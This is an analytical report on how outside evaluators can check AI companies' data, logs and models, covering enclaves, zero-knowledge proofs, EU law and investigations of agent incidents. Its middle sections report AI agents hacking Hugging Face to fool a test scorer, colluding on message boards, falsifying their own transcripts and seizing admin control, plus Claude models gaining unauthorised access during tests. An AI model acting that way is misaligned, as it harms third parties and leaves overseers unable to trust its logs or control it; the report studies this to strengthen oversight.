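Anthropic considers the attack impractical against its real system because it analyses a random sample of chats and reveals the dates covered only afterwards. If it sampled one chat in 400, for example, an attacker would have to plant about 20,000 chats to get 49 into the sample, and the target's own chat would have only a 1-in-400 chance of being included. *CLIOPATRA* responds that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance and might be able to plant enough chats.

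Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and couldn't. But they worked from the finished summaries, so they didn't test whether an attacker could plant chats beforehand. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially. This should make accidental leaks less likely and deliberate attacks harder, but it will also hide more of the rare behaviour that interests safety researchers.

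### Secure enclaves

With a remote query, the company can read the evaluator's code, and the evaluator has to trust that the company ran it. A secure enclave can solve both problems. It is a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so even the machine's owner can't see what it is processing.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the procedure. The company and the evaluator first agree on the code. Once the code is loaded, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of each layer of software and signs it with a built-in key. Both sides use a service they trust to check the signatures and confirm that the enclave contains only the agreed software. They then send in their encrypted material, such as the company's model and the evaluator's test questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and erases everything else.

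OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tried this in 2024 with five rows of public biology data and GPT-2, an old public model. The whole process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. The computation took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the test. Trask and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 5% from the enclave hardware, so computation probably won't take up most of the time in a small test.

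The first live tests of a company's private model came in August 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, report that Google let outsiders test a Gemini Flash-Lite model without showing them its weights or seeing their questions. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, used unpublished questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions to try to elicit harmful content relevant to Singapore.

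Neither test examined training data or logs, but an enclave could hold those too. *Auditor in a box* describes a demonstration in which a public language model inside an enclave carries out agreed commands on private data. An evaluator could use this arrangement to run its own classifier on a company's chat logs without the evaluator seeing the logs or the company seeing the classifier.

Large models need many chips, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips could leak secrets about a model. Researchers have also found ways to break into earlier enclaves. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* judges the basic hardware ready for use, but the software for examining a model's internal activity inside an enclave still has to be built and tested.

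Even a perfect enclave proves only that the agreed code ran on whatever the company loaded. It can't show whether the company deleted damaging chat logs beforehand. A company could also load a safer model than the one it sells. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a public register of signed test results that would let users check whether the model they are using is the one that passed. This would help users detect a swapped model, but it wouldn't reveal missing logs.

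### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a friend wants to convince him that they differ. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. The friend then says whether he swapped them. If they repeat this 20 times, a friend who was guessing would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right every time. The man soon becomes convinced that the balls differ, but he never learns which one is red.

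For training data, the company would first publish a commitment, a short code calculated from all the documents that would no longer match them if anyone changed a word. The company would then run the agreed search and turn each step of the calculation into an equation. Its software would use these equations to produce a proof that the answer is correct for the committed documents, which the evaluator would check without seeing the documents. A company that altered the answer would have almost no chance of passing this check, and unlike with an enclave, the evaluator wouldn't have to trust the hardware.

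The main obstacle is the amount of computing required, since producing a proof usually takes thousands of times as much as the original calculation. Suppose a language model needs ten seconds on one chip to judge a conversation. Judging 250,000 conversations would take 29 days. At a thousand times the work, producing the proof would take the same chip 79 years, or 1,000 chips about a month. A company could more easily produce a proof for a simple count or keyword search on a modest collection.

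Zero-knowledge proofs, like enclaves, cannot show whether the company left out documents before making its commitment. The commitment shows only that nobody has changed the documents since then.

### Checking that the data are complete

An evaluator can look for missing chat logs by planting conversations. Over several months, the evaluator could hold 300 conversations with the chatbot through ordinary accounts, include a unique phrase in each, and later search the company's full logs for those phrases. If the search finds all 300, the rule of three implies that the logs are probably missing less than 1% of such conversations. The planted conversations would have to resemble the ones under study, because a company might remove conversations about suicide but keep all those about cooking. The company must also be unable to recognise the evaluator's accounts.

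Training data are harder to check because an evaluator can't usually add documents to them. However, Tlaie and Farrell describe tests that use a model's answers to infer whether a particular text was in its training data. If a model could reproduce long passages of an unusual document missing from the company's dataset, the dataset would probably be incomplete. If it couldn't reproduce any such passages, that would prove little, because models don't memorise all of their training data.

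A stronger check would have to start during training. The company could commit to each batch of documents as it used them and save copies of the model along the way. An evaluator could later choose a few stretches of training at random, have the company repeat them inside an enclave, and check whether each rerun produced the next saved copy. This would be expensive and difficult, and it wouldn't work for existing models whose developers didn't keep the necessary records.

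These checks require more access, which creates security risks of its own. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, consulted 39 experts for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They identify seven risks of outside evaluation:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
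- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive material
- compromised login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

Hurel and colleagues treat training data as a separate type of access from the model's internals, with its own risks. The last three risks they list seem the most relevant to a remote search of documents or chats, because the evaluator never receives the model's weights. They recommend giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time, and sharing as little data as possible. These rules are sensible when everyone trusts the data, but an evaluator who sees only the minimum will struggle to notice missing data. A company could let a second person inspect its storage systems on site without giving that person the evaluator's questions or results.

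### Whether European law reaches chatbots

The European Union's Digital Services Act now covers ChatGPT, but as of December 2026 researchers can't yet use it to demand OpenAI's data. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August. It is the first AI chatbot to fall under the Act, according to Schumacher's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026).

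Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two routes to data. One covers data that is already publicly visible, as Marsh and Seiling (2026) explain in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. The Commission has enforced this rule against the social network X, as part of a decision that imposed a €120 million fine. This route probably won't help much with ChatGPT, because most of its conversations are private.

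Researchers who want non-public data must apply through a national regulator. They must be independent of commercial interests, able to protect the data, and able to show that they need it to study "systemic risks" in the EU. This route has been fully open since October 2025. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using it to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites.

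It is still unclear whether the second route will cover ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, based on its search function's 159.1 million users in the EU, but people also use it without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare this with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not its private messages. They also see a case for treating ChatGPT's chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If regulators accept that argument, researchers could seek data on how the chatbot affects children or users' mental health, since the Act covers both risks.

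Even then, OpenAI would select and extract the data itself. The Act also requires independent audits, and Tlaie and Farrell note that auditors get access to source code and all relevant data. An auditor would therefore be much better able than a researcher to find out whether OpenAI had left anything out.

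## The Hugging Face attack: what 1,300 agent transcripts could and could not show

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Outside researchers were able to establish what the agents had done and how they had worked together because OpenAI eventually gave them nearly all the relevant transcripts. They could not establish how training had produced such agents, or whether the agents would have done something worse, because the terms of the investigation excluded those questions and OpenAI had shut down the model that did most of the hacking.

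### The attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, an agent has to exploit a specified software vulnerability to obtain secret data called a flag. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written jointly with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes what happened after OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of these agents on 7 July.

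OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all installed software from the same internal store. Some agents noticed traces of the others there and began leaving messages. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help, which started the main message board. Its conclusion was plausible, since ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks have no solution of the specified kind. About 1,200 agents used the board, and they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

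Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, so they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI wasn't running that check. The agents still spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and many hoped that private data on Hugging Face would show how it worked.

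On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon, agents were running their own code on the company's servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for several hours quickly joined in. By early 12 July, they had reached private database records and private code. Many agents, including all the main coordinators, then stopped at the same moment, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

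### Seven questions and how well the evidence answers them

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its full chain of thought. To analyse the data, they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

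OpenAI set the investigation period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. METR calls its answers preliminary and didn't grade them, but the evidence for them varies widely.

| Agreed question | What the investigators found | How well the evidence answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part, and what were they for? | About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model | Well for which models, but the research model's purpose rests on OpenAI's word |
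| What instructions did the agents have? | ExploitGym tasks, with an order to use only the specified vulnerability | Well for OpenAI's instructions, less well for whether agents took each other's messages as orders |
| What did the agents do, and in what order? | A detailed account of 8 to 13 July | Well for those days, poorly for late June and early July |
| What was their reasoning, and how did it change? | Most wanted information about the scorer, and many wanted to help other agents | Fairly well |
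| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Yes from automated checks, with little sign of hiding from people | Well for automated checks, poorly for people |
| Did they collaborate significantly? | Yes, with assignments, shared tools and joint experiments | Very well |
| Did ExploitGym contribute to the behaviour? | Yes, because impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat | Poorly, since nobody tested the explanation |

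The evidence is strongest on collaboration because the agents collaborated through the messages themselves. One agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 agents chosen at random had received work that originated with it. Some agents with little time left volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, so that others could learn from the results. It is harder to tell how much the teamwork achieved. The agents never found a general way past the scorer during the period, and some of their coordination may have been a distraction.

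The transcripts changed the account of the agents' motives. The Decoder, summarising OpenAI's first account in July, wrote that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. The investigators had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labelled about 60% as mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) also cautions that a model's written reasoning isn't always the reasoning that produced its actions.

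OpenAI asked the investigators to consider whether impossible tasks in ExploitGym led agents to look for other agents. This explanation is plausible, because an agent with an impossible task can pass only by cheating. But testing a cause requires a comparison, and the investigators had transcripts only from agents that had used the board. If they had also had transcripts from agents that never found it, they could have checked whether those agents had fewer impossible tasks. A better test would be to rerun the same model with only solvable tasks and see whether it still looked for other agents.

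### Three topics left out

In July, before the investigation began, METR published a proposal for what such inquiries should cover. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators to find the "motives" behind misbehaviour and learn how training and deployment had produced them. The agreement with OpenAI left out three of the proposal's topics.

The transcripts could not show whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki and several other sites, and that OpenAI hadn't disclosed these hijackings. To find out how common such incidents are, an investigator would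 have to search OpenAI's other agent runs and find out how many of them gave an agent the opportunity to do something similar.

The agreement also left out whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. The transcripts contain a few hints. One agent considered using a hijacked system to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for permission. Another agent, apparently the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials, vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent complied. A different agent held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's servers but continued the attack. These anecdotes show that some agents observed limits in July, but not whether those limits would hold if an agent had more to gain. An experimenter could find out by putting the model in varied situations.

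The third omission was how the behaviour arose in training. One OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they were so ready to help each other. The investigators weren't allowed to pursue this. They would have needed to see the training tasks and what OpenAI had rewarded, and ideally to compare the model before and after that training. OpenAI needs the answer most, because agents will still tend to look for another message board after it blocks one.

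### How the choice of transcripts shaped the findings

On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts and later another 200 or so. Its staff had selected them by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the vulnerabilities the agents had used. This is a reasonable way to find agents that broke in, but it can miss agents that spent their time organising others or building tools. The full copy of the message board arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

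On the second visit, they estimated how much was missing from their transcripts. They took 100 random messages from the board, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and could trace only three of those 15 to agents in the transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. With so small a sample, three out of 15 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 4% to 48%. OpenAI then did the same with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them, which narrows the range to 20–30%. OpenAI put the share at roughly 30%, to allow for some agents that the search had missed.

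OpenAI sent the investigators that estimate on 12 August and invited them back for a fuller set of transcripts. On 3 August, the investigators had asked for broader data but offered to publish without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI had chosen that option because collecting everything would take too long. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July in which either model mentioned the message board. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

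With the new transcripts, the investigators could see who had written and read most messages, and could reconstruct large joint projects from start to finish. They discovered that agents had falsified some of their records, and that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of some project, was the name of an agent, usually the one that had handed out many assignments. If METR had published after the second visit, it would have reported much less about how the agents organised themselves and nothing about the falsified records.

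### Tracing 100 messages

The investigators checked the larger set in the same way. The board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events, so each message on the board should also appear in the transcript of the agent that wrote it. The investigators drew another 100 messages at random, leaving out files, and had an AI agent search every transcript for the action that produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For another six, it found the agent that wrote the message but not the action, and for one it found neither.

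METR concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board, and that its transcripts contained a bit over 90% of that activity. The sample supports the second figure, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 97%. It is slightly too small to establish the first, because 99 successes in 100 are compatible with a true share of 94.6%. Even so, this is a large improvement on the earlier 30%. It also supports the answer about which models took part, because if nearly every message came from these transcripts, other models can't have written much of the board.

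Tracing messages to transcripts is a better check than a company's assurance that it has handed over everything, because messages from any withheld transcript would have no match. But OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, and a dishonest company could remove a transcript and its messages together. The agents could also have deleted messages, since by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, they had gained administrator control of the system hosting it. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and think it unlikely that the copy was materially altered.

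The method also can't detect agents that joined the attack without posting, or conversations held elsewhere. Agents did communicate by other routes, including files on an outside service. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through its software store. The investigators found this plausible but didn't examine it closely.

### A missing model, missing times and missing fragments

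The investigators couldn't question or test the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it. The precaution is understandable for a model that had just hacked another company, but it ruled out the most direct way to test any explanation of the behaviour. If the investigators suspected that an agent joined in because its task was impossible, they couldn't change the task and run the agent again to check.

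The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't recover them with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had happened to see a clock, for example in a reply from a website, and spaced the actions in between evenly. If an agent saw the time *t*₁ and then, *n* steps later, the time *t*₂, they dated the *k*th step in between to

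*t* = *t*₁ + (*k*/*n*)(*t*₂ − *t*₁).

If the clock readings were 14:00 and 14:10 with 20 steps between them, the fifth step would be at 14:02:30. To test the method, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by nine hours. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster. The estimates are good enough to reconstruct the course of the attack over several days, but not always to determine which agent did something first.

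Many transcripts also had gaps. Sometimes an agent's computing environment reset, which returned the agent to an earlier state and erased the record of what it had just done. One agent noted in its chain of thought that it didn't remember sending some of its own messages on the board. The investigators estimate that resets erased 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. An unknown share of transcripts also ended too early, so the investigators know little about the agents' final answers. Those answers would have shown how many agents went through with the cheating they had planned.

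### AI agents as analysts

Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If the average were only two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read each one and about 65 working years to read all 1,300. The investigators had six days on site, so they used AI agents for most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that had taken part in the attack.

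These analysts wrote well over a thousand pages and made many mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when it made a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the submission.

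The investigators say they can't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them, though they didn't notice it doing so. The model's errors matter most for findings that something didn't happen. A person can check a claim that an agent wrote a particular message by looking up the message. But METR's finding that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and that none did, depends on the model having recognised every such case. Its search for falsified records had missed several known examples, including one by the agent that started the board.

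Investigators could measure this weakness by inserting invented examples of the behaviour into some transcripts and counting how many the analysts find. They could also have another company's model repeat the most important searches, and both checks would take far less than 65 years. A model with public weights could run on OpenAI's own computers, so the transcripts wouldn't have to leave the company.

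### Transcripts that the agents had falsified

Agents falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, making them show actions or results different from what had happened. According to their chains of thought, the agents wanted to convince the scorer that they had obtained their flags properly, and weren't trying to deceive people. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since the search missed some cases.

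All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests. Agents also tried to rewrite earlier parts of their transcripts, apparently without success. METR thinks extensive hidden falsification is unlikely, because it would expect to have seen some cases between a small test and a perfect forgery. This is a good argument, but it assumes the AI analysts would have noticed such cases. METR concedes that a good enough forgery might leave no sign in the transcript.

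Investigators can't safely treat a log as a neutral record of what a system did, as they usually do, when the system can influence what goes into the log. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, but an unredacted transcript can still contain false entries that the company doesn't know about. Storing logs where nobody can change them or using a cryptographic commitment doesn't solve this problem, because both methods also preserve entries that were false when they were written.

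A second record that the agent can't reach would help much more. If a transcript shows an agent idle for a minute when Hugging Face's server recorded it downloading files, the transcript is wrong. An investigator could compare a random sample of 300 actions with such records. If they all matched, the investigator could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that less than about 1% of the entries were false. But agents are most likely to falsify records of the actions they want to hide, so the investigator should also check the most important actions individually.

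In this case, the chain of thought served as a partial second record. Agents wrote openly about their tests and whether the tests had worked, and a search for agents planning to disguise their reasoning found none. This openness probably made the falsified entries easier to spot.

The falsified entries affect some of the seven answers more than others. The evidence for collaboration comes largely from the board, and Hugging Face has its own record of the break-in. The answer about concealment is more vulnerable, because an agent that hid its actions well would look like one that had nothing to hide.

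### What developers should record and keep

A year before the attack, Ezell and colleagues set out what an investigator would need to explain an incident. They sort causes into three kinds: how the developer built the system, the circumstances it was working in, and errors in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. Each kind needs different evidence. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract private data by emailing hidden instructions. Public notices describe the flaw but do not show whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. An engineer might repair those two faults differently, but an investigator could distinguish them only by using the logs.

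| What Ezell and colleagues want available | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Everything that went into and came out of the agent, including its reasoning | Yes for nearly all agents on the board, with small gaps |
| The time of each entry | Only approximate start and end times for each transcript |
| The exact version of the model, in a form investigators can run again | No, because OpenAI had deactivated the main model |
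| Training methods, and a log of changes between versions | No, because training was outside the scope |
| What the agent's tools did, and their state before, during and after | A copy of the message board from 20 July |

Some of the evidence relevant to the last row was also lost. Agents were already leaving each other messages in the software store in June. On 6 July, after the agents' heavy use had caused an outage, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store. OpenAI says this erased all the earlier messages. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch, in which an agent discovers a message board that others are already using. Saving a copy of the old store before replacing it would have preserved much better evidence of how the behaviour spread.

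Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a set period and extending it when something needs investigation. They would keep logs longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent can spend a user's money. They accept that storage costs money and that logs can contain private information. The privacy objection is much weaker for a company's internal tests, because most of those transcripts contain no customer's words. A sensible policy would keep internal test transcripts for years, with exact times, and preserve a runnable copy of any model involved in a serious incident. OpenAI could keep that copy encrypted and run it only in a sealed environment, under the investigators' supervision.

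### Objections to the scope and the redactions

Many people who welcomed the report still thought OpenAI had too much control over it. Some objected that the agreed dates excluded both the origin of the message boards and the agents' later takeover of parts of OpenAI's own systems. The takeover may be the more worrying event, since it concerns whether a company can control its models at all. One critic argued that the investigators should have demanded the earlier records and withdrawn if OpenAI refused. Others said a report is not independent if the company under investigation can remove material from it and decide whether the investigators may come back. They wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates American air crashes.

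OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also withheld some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions. METR itself decided what was important, as it had in its earlier Frontier Risk Report.

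METR says it knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected its decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. It still stands by its claims and conclusions. It also says OpenAI was very forthcoming and supplied more data when asked.

The critics are right about who set the agenda, but if the investigators had withdrawn, things would probably have been worse, because the public would have had only OpenAI's own report, which came out the same day. The investigators hadn't seen that report in advance, and checking it wasn't part of their task. The limits on scope seem more damaging than the redactions, because readers can allow for a missing passage that the investigators' report marks, but they can't learn from it what the agents did after 13 July.

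### METR's inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on 21 July prompted Anthropic to have AI agents search about 141,000 of its own transcripts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, reported that the search had found cases in which Claude models reached the internet during hacking tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

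The search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR, and that the missing set contained a fourth incident, from January. METR's inquiry had therefore led staff to the fourth incident before METR published anything. By then the incident was about seven months old. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic stores what users and Claude write for 30 days by default. If Anthropic had deleted these transcripts on that schedule, nobody could have found the incident this way.

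Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. Claude found the four known incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but finding four known incidents is a weak test of the search. A search that missed 30% of such incidents would still have a 24% chance of finding all four. Anthropic also already knew what those four looked like.

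The same outside company had built the test in all four incidents. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic identified two recurring faults: Claude tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real, and it was willing to take harmful actions to complete its task. Anthropic made this diagnosis itself, so an outside check would be valuable.

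METR's terms at Anthropic are broader than at OpenAI. It has eight weeks, with an option to extend, and can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. With this access, METR could look for a wider pattern, which it couldn't do at OpenAI. As of early December 2026, METR has published no findings from the inquiry. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's November report on Anthropic, which is about automating research, is a separate project.

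## Evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic: which claims their access allows them to test

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with about the same access as an employee. Anthropic has since given six people from METR close to that level of access. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, but limited each to agreed questions. Apollo Research, one of the four, studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, and will test four claims about OpenAI's models. Its access should be enough to test the one about how OpenAI trained them. Finding no problem with the other three will be weaker evidence, because a model could misbehave without anyone noticing.

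An evaluator already working at OpenAI would have had the records of the Hugging Face attack from the start and known whom to ask, whereas METR's investigators had only six days there. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that many safety researchers, including Apollo's, think outside observers could have prevented the attack. That seems optimistic, since OpenAI's own staff had full access and didn't prevent it.

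### From the pledges to the agreements

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his pledge in an essay on 12 September, writing that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access" at his company too. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says such access should let evaluators watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release, talk to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Later in September, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that includes independent evaluation but, as The Indian Express notes, doesn't specify how to conduct it.

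Anthropic's first partner was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, but they announced the partnership before settling what Faculty could see or publish. METR's arrangement followed on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, it belongs to the highest of three levels Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

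OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quote the announcement at length. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports which evaluators OpenAI will pay.

| Evaluator | Questions | Access | Duration | Staff contact | Funding | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, at OpenAI | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems | Four months | Staff approved by OpenAI | Paid | Two reports, from which OpenAI can redact evidence |
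| METR, at OpenAI | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Saved models, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Not stated | Not stated | Unpaid, but may accept computing credits | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Are OpenAI's alignment tests good enough? | The tests, their results, safety documents, selected models | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Unpaid, but may accept computing credits | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
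| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training? | Models' internal activity | Not stated | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Paid | Some findings |
| METR, at Anthropic | How great are the risks, what incidents have occurred, and what are the company's practices? | Internal systems, except customer data, legal advice and model design | From October 2026 | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | METR's own money | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
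| Faculty, at Anthropic | How do models behave, and do their safeguards work? | Employee-like access promised, but more limited so far | Five-year investment plan | Promised | Anthropic pays | Still more limited than METR's |

METR can decide what to investigate within OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a numerical reward for each attempt. It can also change its plans as it learns more. But OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed, which also covered incidents in internal use. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on the two organizations agreeing on its scope.

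These are long periods by the industry's standards. WFAE's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had four working days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, one fewer than agreed. Apollo, by comparison, will have six people at OpenAI for four months.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the only one in the table that clearly allows an evaluator to check whether a company follows its own rules. METR's staff have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. However, they don't have customer data, so they can't determine how often Claude harms the public. They also can't verify that the model has to write down long chains of reasoning, because they don't have details of its design. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*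 reports that Anthropic fears leaks of the design because evaluators may also work for its rivals, but that it will generally try to share the design when the stakes justify it.

### Apollo's four claims

In Apollo's agreement, "subversion" means a model trying to get around the rules and safeguards that keep it, or later models, under human control. In the next table, the claims and the promised evidence come from the published terms. The last two columns and the discussion that follows are the author's analysis.

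| Claim | Evidence promised | What would refute it | What a clean result would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Relevant code and data, the model's reasoning and rewards during training, saved copies of the model | Subversive attempts that earned more than honest attempts at the same task | Support, if the records are complete |
| Strong tests do not elicit subversion | OpenAI's test results, and models for Apollo to test | One repeatable case that the testers didn't ask for | Mainly a failure to refute |
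| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | Monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | One confirmed attempt | A failure to refute, unless Apollo can also search what the monitors didn't flag |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | The same reasoning records and monitoring systems | A confirmed attempt with no sign of it in the reasoning | Support for the kinds of subversion that Apollo tried |

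A clean result supports a claim only to the extent that Apollo would have found something if the claim were false. Let *p* be an evaluator's confidence in the claim beforehand, and *d* the chance that the investigation would expose a false claim. If true claims always produce clean results, the evaluator's confidence after a clean result should be

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)).

Suppose an evaluator is 50% confident in a claim and would have a 90% chance of exposing it if it were false. If the evaluator finds no problem, that confidence should rise to 91%. With only a 10% chance of exposing a false claim, the same result should raise it to just 53%. Apollo will therefore need evidence about its chance of exposing a false claim, as well as about the models.

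### Rewards during training

Apollo can examine the claim about training more directly than the other claims, because OpenAI records the rewards. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned above-average rewards. Suppose a model attempts one task 1,000 times. It works honestly in 990 attempts, earning 0.4 on average, and disables a monitor in the other ten, earning 0.9. Training on those attempts would encourage the model to disable the monitor. If the ten attempts had earned only 0.2, training would have discouraged that behavior. Apollo has to compare attempts at the same task, because a model may resort to subversion mainly on hard tasks, where every attempt earns little.

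If Apollo searched all the attempts and found none in which subversion was rewarded, that would be good evidence for the claim. A sample would be less convincing, because by the rule of three, finding no rewarded subversion in 30,000 randomly chosen attempts shows only that it probably happened in fewer than one attempt in 10,000. A training run of ten million attempts could still contain up to 1,000 cases. Apollo will also receive only the records that it and OpenAI consider relevant, so it needs to know how those records were chosen.

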